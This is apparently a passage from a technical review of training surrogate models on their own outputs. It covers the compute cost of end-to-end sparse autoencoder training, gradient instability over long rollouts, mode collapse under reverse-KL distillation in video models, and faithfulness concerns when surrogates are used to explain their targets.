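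End-to-end training of an autoencoder needs no rollout, but Braun and colleagues still report that it takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. Karvonen estimates that the difference can be far larger for a team that trains six autoencoders at a middle layer. Comparing final outputs takes about four times the computation of a single forward pass. Ordinary training can stop that pass halfway through the network, which halves the computation, and can share the stored activations among all six autoencoders. Collecting activations with the end-to-end loss can therefore take up to 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

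Gradients through a long loop are unstable for the same reason that errors are. The gradient of a loss with respect to an output T steps earlier is a product of T derivatives. If each step multiplies small changes by 1.1, the gradient grows 117-fold over 50 steps, and at 0.9 it shrinks to 0.5% of its original size. Systems with the worst drift therefore also give the most erratic training signal. Wang and colleagues let the gradient pass through a single prediction, and O'Neill and Reid stopped it altogether.

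Training on a model's own outputs can also narrow what it produces. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-rCM*, discuss a popular method for video models that minimises the reverse KL divergence, Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)), where q is the surrogate's distribution and p the target's. An output that the surrogate never produces adds nothing to this sum, so the loss does not directly penalise the surrogate for leaving out kinds of video that the target would produce. They describe the method as sensitive to its starting point and prone to this sort of collapse, and recommend a phase of teacher forcing first. O'Neill and Reid, Yang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues also started from a model or a correction already trained open-loop. These experiments therefore support adding to open-loop training, but not dropping it.

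Querying the target costs little when it is a layer or a language model, and far more when people have to answer.

When a surrogate is meant to explain its target, the main drawback of training it on its own states may be a loss of faithfulness. The studies that replaced several layers and trained on propagating errors used final outputs or clean activations as targets, not the original layer's output on the drifted input. Testing that target would require only a small model and the protocol swap that revealed the compensation.
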